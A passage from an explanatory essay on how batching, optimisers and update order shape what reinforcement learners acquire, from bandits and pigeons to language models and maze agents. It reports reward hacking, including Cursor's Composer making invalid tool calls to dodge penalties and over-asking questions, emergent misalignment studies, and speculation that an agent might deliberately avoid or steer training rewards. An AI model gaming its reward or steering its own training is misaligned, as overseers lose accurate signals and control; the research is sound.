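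In the three-cue example, this rescaling makes batching harmful. With single episodes, the gradients for A and B have the same typical size, so Adam scales them alike and the ratio after 64 episodes is still four. With batches of 64, A's averaged gradient has a typical size of 0.064 and B's has 0.016, because B's gradients mostly cancel. Adam divides each average by its own typical size, so one batch moves B about as far as A, but in a random direction. Once Adam's running averages have settled, the batch learner needs about 16 batches, or roughly a thousand episodes, to reach the ratio that single-episode updates reach in 64 episodes. In a real network many features share each weight, so the effect would be less clear-cut.

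Adam also needs a different step-size correction. When the batch shrinks, Hilton and colleagues divide the step size by the square root of the reduction factor, so going from 64 episodes to one means dividing by 8, whereas plain SGD would require dividing by 64.

PPO complicates this by limiting how far the policy may move from the version that collected the latest batch. If the batch shrinks, that version is more recent, and the same limit lets the policy change faster per episode. Hilton and colleagues instead measured the limit from a moving average of recent policies. They tested this on 16 simple video games with a relative of PPO called phasic policy gradient, shrinking the batch by reducing the number of copies of each game running in parallel from 256 to one. The final normalised score differed by 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches, or by 0.019 without one game whose behaviour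 they could not explain.

Language models can also be trained with very small batches. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) varied the batch size from 4,096 text sequences down to one. Some earlier researchers had found small batches unstable. Marek and colleagues attribute this largely to the decay rate of Adam's average of squared gradients, which people often leave unchanged when they shrink the batch. The average decays at a fixed rate per update, so with small batches it covers very little text. When they instead kept its half-life constant in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), training on one sequence per update was stable and did as well as large batches, or better, for the same computation.

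These results make it harder to argue that machines need large batches to learn at all, but we cannot tell from scores whether a learner follows C or A.

### The second-order difference

Even with plain SGD, sequential and accumulated updates differ slightly, and the difference has a direction. Take two episodes with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, which the learner tries to reduce, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the starting weights $\theta$. Accumulating both gradients before moving gives

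$$\theta_{\text{acc}}=\theta-\varepsilon\,(g_1+g_2)$$

A sequential learner takes the first step and then computes the second gradient from where it has arrived. To first order, that gradient is $g_2-\varepsilon H_2g_1$, where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_2$. So

$$\theta_{\text{seq}}=\theta-\varepsilon\,(g_1+g_2)+\varepsilon^2H_2g_1+O(\varepsilon^3)$$

The last full term depends on which episode came first. Averaging over both orders gives

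$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,(H_1g_2+H_2g_1)=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

On average, sequential updating also pushes the weights towards places where the gradients from two episodes agree, so that a step that helps with one also helps with the other.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the calculation to a whole pass through $N$ examples, shuffled into batches of size $B$. The average path follows, approximately, a loss with two added penalties:

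$$\widetilde L=L+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2+\frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{4B}\,\Gamma$$

$\Gamma$ measures how much the gradient varies between examples. If the batch contains all the data, the last term vanishes. For smaller batches, the term depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon/B$, so doubling both the batch size and the step size leaves it nearly unchanged.

Smith and colleagues trained networks to classify small photographs. Adding the penalty by hand improved the accuracy of a network trained with small steps, and the best penalty strength was the same as the best ordinary step size. Replacing each step with 16 smaller steps on the same batch lowered the best accuracy from 93.5 to 88.8 per cent. This suggests that the size of the individual step matters, at least for this network, and that the randomness of small batches is not the whole explanation. The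 derivation assumes that the weights move little during one pass through the data, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. It also covers only plain SGD, but *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) gives the corresponding analysis for Adam.

In reinforcement learning, this push towards agreement can strengthen accidental cues, even though episodes agree about A and disagree about B. In the three-cue example with $s=4$, suppose the learner approaches twice. In one episode all three cues are present and it succeeds, and in the other only B is present and it fails. If the learner accumulates the two changes before applying them, B gains 1 and loses 1. If it instead updates after each episode, starting with the success, B gains 1 and then loses only 0.54, ending at 0.46. In the reverse order, B loses 1 and then gains 1.46, which also leaves it at 0.46. With a step a tenth as large,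 B ends at 0.005.

The remainder comes from the factor $1-p$ in the update rule. The more likely the learner already is to approach, the less a failed approach lowers the weights. This bias is present in every failure, although a learner that favours B also approaches it more often and fails more often, which works against the bias. By contrast, in Smith's image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, a more confident mistake brings a larger correction.

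Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, apply the second-order argument to the training of language models. Their starting point is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which a model writes several answers to the same question and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

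If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Scoring each answer against other attempts at the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a phrase that happens to appear in both right answers is reinforced along with the reasoning.

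A GRPO update adds up steps towards good answers and steps away from bad ones. Shigida and Yu ask what would change if the learner alternated between these steps instead. The formula above implies that alternation favours weights at which the two kinds of step point in the same direction. That could matter because good and bad answers to one question share most of their wording, so making a bad answer less likely tends to make the good one less likely too. The effect shrinks as the number of answers per update grows, but Shigida and Yu expect that number to stay at 32 or below on a reasonable budget.

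The researchers tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, using a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o supplied the good solutions, and the researchers made bad ones by inserting errors. Training soon diverged with accumulated updates but not with alternating updates, where the agreement between the two gradients also fell more slowly.

The experiment is weak evidence for the theory. The alternating run used half the accumulated run's step size instead of the planned factor of about 0.71, and the smaller steps alone could have prevented the divergence. The solutions came from a fixed collection, whereas in reinforcement learning they would come from the model's current behaviour. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiment used AdamW, a version of Adam. Shigida and Yu describe their post as unfinished. Even without these problems, the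 experiment would have shown only that one schedule is more stable.

### Accidental cues in large models

Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out Your Album!*, tested an accidental cue in models that answer questions about pictures. On half of the training images, they printed an invented username and ID number, picked at random from five pairs. The names had nothing to do with the questions or the answers.

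To see whether the names affected learning, the researchers gave two copies of a model the same batch, once with the names and once without, and compared the directions of the two resulting gradients. A similarity of 100 per cent means the same direction. For the model Qwen-VL, the average similarity rose with batch size on all five collections of images:

| Image collection | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 |
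|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 92.0 | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| GQA | 91.4 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| OCR-VQA | 88.8 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| TextVQA | 78.4 | 81.1 | 84.6 |
| VisualGenome | 89.0 | 92.0 | 92.2 |

Ju and colleagues conclude that small batches let models pick up chance links between names and answers, and they recommend larger batches or accumulated gradients as a defence. Their measurements don't support this advice, because they reset the model after every step and so compared one update from one image with one update from eight. The relevant comparison is between eight single updates and one batch of eight, which give the same result in the three-cue example. Marek and colleagues, by contrast, recommend against accumulating gradients in most cases because it wastes computation.

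A change in the gradient's direction also doesn't necessarily reflect a link between name and answer. Printed text alters the image itself, and ordinary edits such as rotating an image or changing its brightness shifted the gradients at least as much as the text did.

The models encoded the names, but nothing suggests that they acquired a disposition to act on them. After training with batches of 32, a simple classifier that read Qwen-VL's internal activity could tell the trained names from new ones more than 90 per cent of the time, up from 85.5 per cent before training. Each name had appeared on about a tenth of the images, so repetition alone may explain this. When asked for the ID that belonged to a name, the model was never right, and its performance on other picture questions changed little in most cases.

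Random rewards are a more extreme test because they make everything the model does an accidental cue. In the version *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes, each answer earns 1 or 0 on a coin flip, regardless of its content. Over many answers, these rewards should not favor any way of reasoning. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 mathematics test, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

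One explanation, described in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is the limit on updates that GRPO inherits from PPO. If an update can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth, a token at 50 per cent can rise by 10 percentage points, but a token at 1 per cent can rise by only 0.2. If this explanation is right, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case could be a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

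Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a test that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers argue that the bias from the limit is too small to matter and that stronger models of other families also improve. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and limits.

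Whichever explanation is right, the model cannot have learned mathematics from the random rewards. The rewards seem to have brought out dispositions it already had. The three-cue arithmetic doesn't allow for this because its learner starts with no dispositions and its updates for good and bad luck are the same size.

Training can also reinforce lucky answers when the reward is correct. If a problem has only a few possible answers, a correct guess gets the same advantage as sound reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) finds such problems even in a training set that researchers treat as open-ended, where they make up 69 per cent of the easiest level and 46 per cent of the hardest. Averaging helps here only if guesses fail often enough to earn less reward than sound reasoning, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

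### Proxies that survive averaging

Averaging doesn't cancel the gain of a systematic proxy, so only episodes in which the proxy and the intended cue don't occur together can separate them. Suppose the proxy C is also present without the intended cue A in a tenth of all episodes, and approaching then earns nothing. C's mean gain falls from 0.0625s to 0.05s, while A's stays the same. This difference is small compared with chance variation, so it takes about 300 episodes, instead of 64, to reach four times its standard deviation. This holds for single updates and for batches.

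Neural networks are also biased towards cues that are easy to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer. The correct answer depends on whether two on-off features differ, so neither is informative by itself. A third feature, the shortcut, matches the answer in most examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right when the shortcut is right and almost always wrong when it isn't, even with enough data that it would have learned the real rule without the shortcut.

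The shortcut gets a head start because it predicts the answer on its own, while the other two features are useful only in combination. Once the shortcut makes the network confidently right on nearly all examples, the gradients from those examples shrink towards zero, leaving little to push the network to learn the real rule.

The theorem requires large batches, and the simulations used 5,000 fresh examples per update, so noise from small batches cannot explain the result. In a batch of that size, a cue that matches the answer only by chance typically does so 49 to 51 per cent of the time. In one simulation the shortcut matched the answer 90 per cent of the time, and a bigger batch would only have given a more precise estimate of that rate.

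If exceptions are common enough, the network eventually learns the real rule. By LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula for a simplified single neuron, cutting the exceptions from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes the real rule grow less than a quarter as fast. In the simulations, the network kept the shortcut even after it had learned the rule, because separate groups of neurons encoded the shortcut and the rule. A learner can therefore act on the intended cue and still keep a disposition to follow the proxy.

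The update rule has more influence here than on C. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in all but 2.5 per cent of the images, then tested them on digits whose colours were uninformative. They trained every version of one standard network until it made no errors on the training images, yet test accuracy ranged from 68 to 92 per cent and was higher with larger update steps.

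Their explanation is that large steps quickly make a network confident. Suppose a network relies on colour, and its confidence is the gap between its score for the digit it picks and its score for the alternative. An exception adds about 17 times as much to the loss as an ordinary image when the gap is 2, and about 24,000 times as much when the gap is 8. At the larger gap, a few exceptions dominate the updates and break up the reliance on colour. With small steps, the network has time to memorise the exceptions one by one and keep using colour for everything else. The steps must not be so large that training collapses, and even large steps would not remove reliance on a proxy without exceptions, like C.

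Zhang and colleagues' experiments give a reason for caution, because most effects of the step size disappeared when they compared networks at the same training loss. Batch size still affected how the learning signal was spread over the network. They did not measure reliance on a proxy in those comparisons, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

It is doubtful whether Barsbey and colleagues' remedy carries over to reinforcement learning, because it depends on confident mistakes producing large corrections. In the three-cue example, the average correction for approaching C alone is proportional to $p(1-p)$. For a learner that approaches C alone 99 per cent of the time, this is a hundredth of the correction a labelled example would produce. Large steps might then lock the proxy in.

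Sometimes the reward itself favours the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that earns the maximum reward while bypassing what the designers intended. In the example, a faulty grader that checked only for C would give a reward of 1 for approaching C without A. If such episodes made up a tenth of the total, C's mean gain would be 0.075s and A's would be 0.0625s. Averaging over more episodes would then make it more certain that C, the proxy, gains more than A.

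A model can learn an exploit only if it comes across it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that during mathematics training, the main directions of change in the weights shifted much more in runs that ended in hacking than in clean ones. They delayed the exploit by keeping the gradients within the directions of a clean run. Their method needs a clean run first, which amounts to outside information about which cue is A.

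A model that learns an exploit may also pick up other dispositions. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that language models that learned to exploit flawed rewards in the company's real training environments went on to misbehave more broadly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute looked for the same effect outside a company's own training systems and found it only in part. A commenter on their post pointed out that misbehaviour was rare on all but one test and that the error bars were fairly wide.

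The two studies also seem to disagree about the proposed remedy of telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, so that it does not associate the exploit with disobedience. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, misbehaviour was highest on average under the instruction "please hack". If the remedy works at all, it does so by changing what the exploit coincides with in every episode, and averaging would preserve that association just as it preserves C.

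## How each update shapes the experience that follows

In the three-cue example, each cue appeared equally often no matter what the learner did. Most learners have more influence over what they experience. An update changes how the learner acts, its actions determine which rewards it receives, and those rewards drive the next update. A learner that updates after every experience repeats this cycle each time. With batches of 64, it repeats the cycle once every 64 experiences, and each update averages out some of the luck. Batching slows the cycle but doesn't remove it, because each batch still comes from the policy that the previous batch produced.

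### Three unlucky pulls

The simplest setting with such a loop is a *bandit*, named after the slot machine. The learner repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives that arm's payoff. Suppose there are two arms that always pay 1 and 0.7, and the learner sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls. Each arm $a$ has a weight $\theta_a$, and a *softmax* policy turns the weights into probabilities:

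$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

*Small steps no more* (2025) writes out Williams's rule for this case. After a pull of arm $a$ that pays $r$, with step size $\alpha$ and no baseline,

$$\theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a+\alpha\,r\,(1-\pi(a)),\qquad \theta_b\leftarrow\theta_b-\alpha\,r\,\pi(b)\ \text{ for every other arm } b$$

With a step size of 1 and equal starting weights, pulling the worse arm first raises its weight by 0.35 and lowers the other arm's by 0.35, so the worse arm's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A second pull of the same arm raises it to 0.76, and a third to 0.82. The chance that the learner starts with three pulls of the worse arm in a row is 0.50 × 0.67 × 0.76, or about 0.25.

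A learner that could average over all possible pulls before updating would avoid this. The exact average gradient for arm $a$ is $\pi(a)\,(r_a-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward, here 0.85. One update adds 0.075 to the better arm's weight and subtracts 0.075 from the other's, which raises the probability of pulling the better arm from 0.50 to 0.54. With single-pull updates, the better arm's lead in weight grows by 1 if the learner pulls that arm and shrinks by 0.7 if it pulls the other. The mean change is 0.15, the same as with the exact gradient, but each individual step is about five to seven times as large.

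Real batches fall in between. With 64 pulls per update, the probability of choosing the better arm is usually between 0.51 and 0.56 after the first update, but in about one batch in twelve, there are so many pulls of the worse arm that this probability falls. As with the three cues, updating after every pull with a step size of 1/64 would be about as safe.

The unlucky learner can recover, but its own updates have made recovery slower. The average push towards the better arm is proportional to the product of the probabilities of choosing each arm. When the probability of choosing the worse arm is 0.82, the push is 60 per cent of its initial size, and at 0.99 it would be 4 per cent.

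*Small steps no more* proves that the probability of choosing the best arm approaches 1 with any constant step size, provided no two arms have the same average reward. This is possible because the factor $1-\pi(a)$ shrinks as an arm becomes more likely to be chosen, so each further reward strengthens that arm less. The other arms therefore never become so unlikely that the learner stops trying them for good.

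Reaching the best policy can take a very long time. In simulations with four arms, all ten runs succeeded quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million pulls, one of the ten runs was still far from the best policy at a step size of 100, and three were at 1,000. Among runs that did not stay stuck for long, those with larger steps ended up closer to the best policy. Larger steps therefore sped up learning later on but raised the risk of getting stuck at the start.

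### When a learner commits for good

Some faster methods lack this protection. *Natural policy gradient* rescales each update to allow for how strongly the weights affect the policy. For a softmax bandit, this means adding $\alpha\,r/\pi(a)$ to the weight of the pulled arm. With exact averages it works very well. After 20 updates, the better of the two arms has a probability of 99.8 per cent, compared with about 89 per cent under the plain rule. With single pulls, it can lock onto the worse arm:

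| Pulls of the worse arm in a row | Its probability, plain rule | Chance of such a start | Its probability, natural gradient | Chance of such a start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |
| Forever | – | 0 | – | 0.33 |

About a third of natural-gradient learners would never pull the better arm even once.

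Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain the difference with a quantity they call the *committal rate*. Imagine that the learner pulls arm $a$ every time, and ask how fast the combined probability of the other arms shrinks:

$$\kappa(a)=\sup\Big\{c\ge 0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\ t^{\,c}\,\big[1-\pi_t(a)\big]<\infty\Big\}$$

For the plain rule the rate is 1, so the other arms' probability falls like $1/t$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit, so the learner eventually tries something else. For natural policy gradient the rate is infinite, because the probability falls exponentially and its sum is finite. Mei and colleagues prove that a method can be certain of finding the best arm only if its rate is at most 1 for every worse arm. They also prove that, unless it has outside information about which arm is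 best, a method of this kind either succeeds with certainty but no faster than $1/t$, or learns faster and sometimes fails.

Mei and colleagues' results hold for batches of any fixed size. A batch of 64 makes an unlucky start much less likely, but still possible. The theory assumes payoffs without noise and covers only the simplest policies, but they use it to explain why PPO, which builds on natural policy gradient, gives such different results from one random starting point to another. Their remedy, which isn't available to an animal, is to train several copies and keep the best. If a third of runs fail, five independent copies all fail only 0.4 per cent of the time.

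### What the learner takes as normal

The two-armed learner strengthened the worse arm because any payoff above zero reinforced the arm just pulled. Subtracting a baseline of 0.85 gives the better arm an advantage of 0.15 and the worse arm an advantage of −0.15, so pulling either one raises the probability of choosing the better arm from 0.50 to 0.54. At the start, a single experience therefore produces the same update as the exact average. A baseline doesn't alter the average gradient, so textbooks present it mainly as a way to reduce noise.

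Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a baseline does more than reduce the noise in updates. They used three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0, and a learner that initially had an 88 per cent chance of choosing the worthless arm and less than a 1 per cent chance of choosing the best. They compared two baselines that differed by 1 but produced equally noisy updates. With the lower baseline, natural policy gradient quickly settled on one arm, which in some of the 15 runs was the 0.7 arm. With the higher baseline, every run moved towards the best arm, though sometimes slowly. The baseline that minimised noise also left some runs on the wrong arm.

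Chung and colleagues call the first pattern *committal*. With a low baseline, nearly everything the learner tries earns more than the baseline, so it does more of whatever it did first. With a high baseline, most actions earn less, so the learner keeps trying others. The ideal baseline lies between the best payoff and the second best, since every pull then favours the best arm, but setting it there requires knowledge of the payoffs that the learner is still trying to gain.

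In practice, designers usually use the learner's own value estimate as the baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient can reach the best policy when the baseline is the true value of the current policy. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, though their noise stays unbounded. Because PPO normally has such a baseline, this result makes permanent lock-in a weaker explanation for PPO's failures.

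But a new learner doesn't know the true value of its policy. If its estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each payoff, three payoffs of 0.7 from the worse arm raise it only to 0.19, so a fourth is still much higher than expected. The same should be true of a brain in which dopamine signals reward prediction error. The first lollipop is the most unexpected, so it should produce the largest update, when the child knows least about what caused it.

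Chung and colleagues also tested agents on a task with several steps, set in a grid of four rooms. The rooms next to the start had goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room had a goal worth 1. Low baselines made the agents settle early, often on poor behavior. With the lowest baseline, they settled on movements that reached no goal within the time limit, because steps that led nowhere still counted as better than the baseline. Agents with high baselines earned more reward, but they kept some of their randomness and never fully settled on the best goal.

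### Rewards that come whatever the learner does

The theorem in *Small steps no more* does not cover arms with equal rewards, the case closest to the question of which rewarded disposition lasts. If both arms gave a reward of 1, the exact average gradient would be zero and the learner would keep choosing each arm with probability 0.50. A learner that updated after each pull without a baseline would raise its probability of choosing the first arm it pulled to 0.73. It would then probably pull that arm again, so its preference would come entirely from luck.

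In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds, regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed rituals clear enough for two observers to agree on when they occurred. One turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner thought the loop described above explained these rituals. A bird repeats whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives.

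One of Skinner's birds developed a ritual of hopping from side to side, and it hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped. After Skinner had let the ritual die out a second time and restarted the timed feeding, the same bird began walking around the cage instead. This fits the idea that the ritual a bird develops depends on chance.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and recorded what the birds did second by second. Four pigeons received food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Just after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings, and food rarely came right after these. As the next delivery approached, they nearly always pecked at the wall with the food opening.

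The way pecking developed is a serious problem for Skinner's account. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly held their heads in the food opening, so food most often followed this behaviour. By Skinner's reasoning it should have grown stronger, but it vanished abruptly and pecking took its place. One bird, which had not pecked in earlier sessions, switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, after nearly 450 food deliveries. Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that most of the birds pecked because pigeons peck at food and these birds had come to expect it at that time. They add that this can't explain every case, since one bird kept its head in the opening until the schedule changed.

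Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, disagreed with both explanations. Their first four pigeons behaved almost identically from the first two sessions on, which is hard to explain by accidental reward. The birds stepped from side to side along the wall with the food hopper, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts, but didn't peck it. When the researchers moved the hopper to the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it instead, much as pigeons do when they forage on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular food brings out parts of the species' normal feeding behaviour, and that the surroundings determine which parts.

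Skinner never gave up his observation, and wrote in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated it many times, often in front of an audience. His critics agree that the birds perform rituals but deny that accidental reward creates them, and they have the better evidence on that point. Reward still had some influence, since Timberlake and Lucas could modify the wall behaviour, within limits, by making food depend on it. The loop seems to work on a few dispositions the bird already has, much as random rewards seemed to bring out habits that Qwen already had.

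### Goals learned one after another

Work on pigeons and bandits shows how early rewards affect actions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether early rewards also affect goals, using agents that learn in batches. The agents saw pictures of an eight-by-eight maze that contained an object with a colour and a shape. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Each episode had a new maze, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

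PPO trained each agent for three million steps on one goal object, then trained some agents for another three million on a second goal. The first analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve had a single goal, one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes, and the other 96 had two goals in sequence. Brown and Young later trained agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an unrewarded object, which brought the total to 298.

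Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue, and gave each agent 100 episodes per pair. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Object scores based on three quarters of an agent's choices predicted which object it preferred in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

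The agents mostly generalised by shape. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses of other colours much more than for other red objects. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Early goals persisted after training moved on to new ones. Agents that had learned to pursue a blue diamond and then a cross still went for blue things and diamonds more than agents trained only on the cross did. Learning an early goal could also weaken the preference for a later one. An agent that learned to pursue a red diamond and then a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent that had only pursued the red cross. Swapping the two stages often changed the final preferences if the goals shared a colour or shape, but had no strong effect if they shared neither.

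Brown and Young explain these results with a small model. An object has features $\phi$, which mark its colour and shape. The agent has a list of weights $w$, and a matrix $S$ describes how readily each feature gains influence and how much it gets confused with others. The object's score is $\phi\cdot Sw$. Training on a goal $\phi^{(g)}$ pushes the weights in one direction until the goal's score reaches a target $1/\tau$. Starting from weights $w_0$, they end at

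$$w=w_0+\frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi^{(g)}\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^2}\;S^{T}\phi^{(g)}$$

Geometrically, each stage of training moves the weights to the nearest point at which the new goal has its target score. The size of the move is proportional to the shortfall, which is how far the goal's score still is from the target. If the agent already values one of the new goal's features, the shortfall is smaller, so training adds less weight to the other feature.

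To see what this implies, take the simplest case, in which all features are equally easy to learn and never confused, the target is 1 and the weights start at 0:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both, alternating until the weights settle | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

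The diamond, which came first, keeps its full strength, and the cross gets half of what it would have got alone. If the diamond were blue and the cross red, they would share no features, and all four features would end at 0.50 in either order.

Animals show the same pattern, called *blocking*. If a tone already predicts food and a light then appears with it, the animal learns little about the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. Brown and Young based their approach partly on a classic model of conditioning that predicts this effect.

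How much did order matter overall? Brown and Young compared their model with one that ignored the order of the stages and one that knew only the last stage. They measured the gap between predicted and actual choices, so lower is better:

| Model | Gap, fitted to all agents | Gap on two-stage agents, fitted only to single-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
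| Knows only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Guesses at random | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Knowing everything an agent had trained on was important for predicting what it would pursue, but knowing the order added very little. In the fit to all agents, a model given both goals without their order closed 96 per cent of the gap between the last-stage model and the full model.

Averages like these may understate the effect of order where it occurs. In half of the 96 two-stage sequences without distractors, the two goals had no feature in common, so order could not have an effect. Brown and Young also suspect that their model does not yet fully capture order effects.

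The experiment was also limited to one algorithm, one kind of network and one kind of task. Each agent had a single random seed, so a surprising preference in any one agent could be due to chance. Averaging over many similar agents partly makes up for this. Persistence was also easy when the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, because nothing then penalised an agent for still liking blue diamonds. These goals therefore passed only a mild version of the test for values.

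Early learning weakened later learning even though the researchers chose which object would be in the maze, so the loop did not cause the order effects either. An agent that could choose its mazes might show a stronger effect, because it could also keep returning to its first goal.

### Can an early goal starve a later one?

Some AI safety researchers think that effects like these could determine an advanced agent's goals. Suppose an agent first learns to pursue diamonds and only later understands that a training process is rewarding it. It could then start to pursue the reward itself. But if pursuing diamonds already earns nearly all the available reward, little gradient would be left to strengthen the new goal, as happened with the real rule in the network that had learned a shortcut first. On this view, a designer could protect a good goal by making sure it forms early.

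Others reply that the order of experiences matters little in large networks. Training may change each weight so slightly that the network's outputs are almost linear in the weights. A given experience then pushes the weights in nearly the same direction whenever it occurs, and all the possible goals are in effect present from the start and strengthen at the same time.

The maze model counts against this reply because its scores are exactly linear in the weights, yet the order of updates still matters. Linearity fixes the direction of each update, but the size depends on the remaining error, which depends on what the agent has already learned. The reply would be right if the errors hardly changed during training, but they must change substantially if the agent masters its task.

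A weaker version of the reply is correct. In a linear learner, early experiences keep their advantage only if later training does not repeat them. In the simplified maze model, the diamond leads the cross by 0.25 after one stage on each goal. Each further round of training on both goals cuts that lead to a quarter of its previous size, until only the overall mix of training affects the result. Later training is more likely to repeat early experiences for a language model trained on well-mixed text than for an agent whose behaviour determines its own data.

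The starvation argument also has a gap. As with any systematic proxy, episodes in which diamonds earn no reward would bring back the pressure to change, so the argument depends heavily on whether the agent ever encounters such episodes.

Suppose a flaw in the environment pays a huge reward for a sequence of 300 exact actions. If the policy takes each action with a probability of 0.9, the full sequence occurs about once in 50 trillion episodes, and no update will ever strengthen it. At 0.99 per action, it occurs about once in 20 episodes. A modest change in behaviour can therefore determine whether a reward affects training at all. An agent that understood this might deliberately avoid such rewards.

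### Training on live users

Companies have begun to run this loop on their customers. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. The company reported that releasing a new version of Tab and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. A model that makes fewer suggestions also gets less feedback from users, so an update of this kind changes what the next one can learn from.

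*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Daily Dose of DS, a publisher of machine learning courses, dates the account to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and checks whether the new version performs worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so users may use several versions in a day.

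This is batch learning with very large batches, which Jackson and colleagues say they need because users' reactions are a noisy signal. They keep the cycle short so that nearly all the data come from the version they are about to update. In a comparison between versions, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

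Averaging over that much data did not prevent reward exploits. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. At first, the company discarded every example with an invalid tool call. This in effect gave those examples an advantage of zero, so the model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, where a failure would have brought a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

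The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not lose reward for code it did not write. It increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward did not penalize asking too many, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if the trend had continued. The company noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

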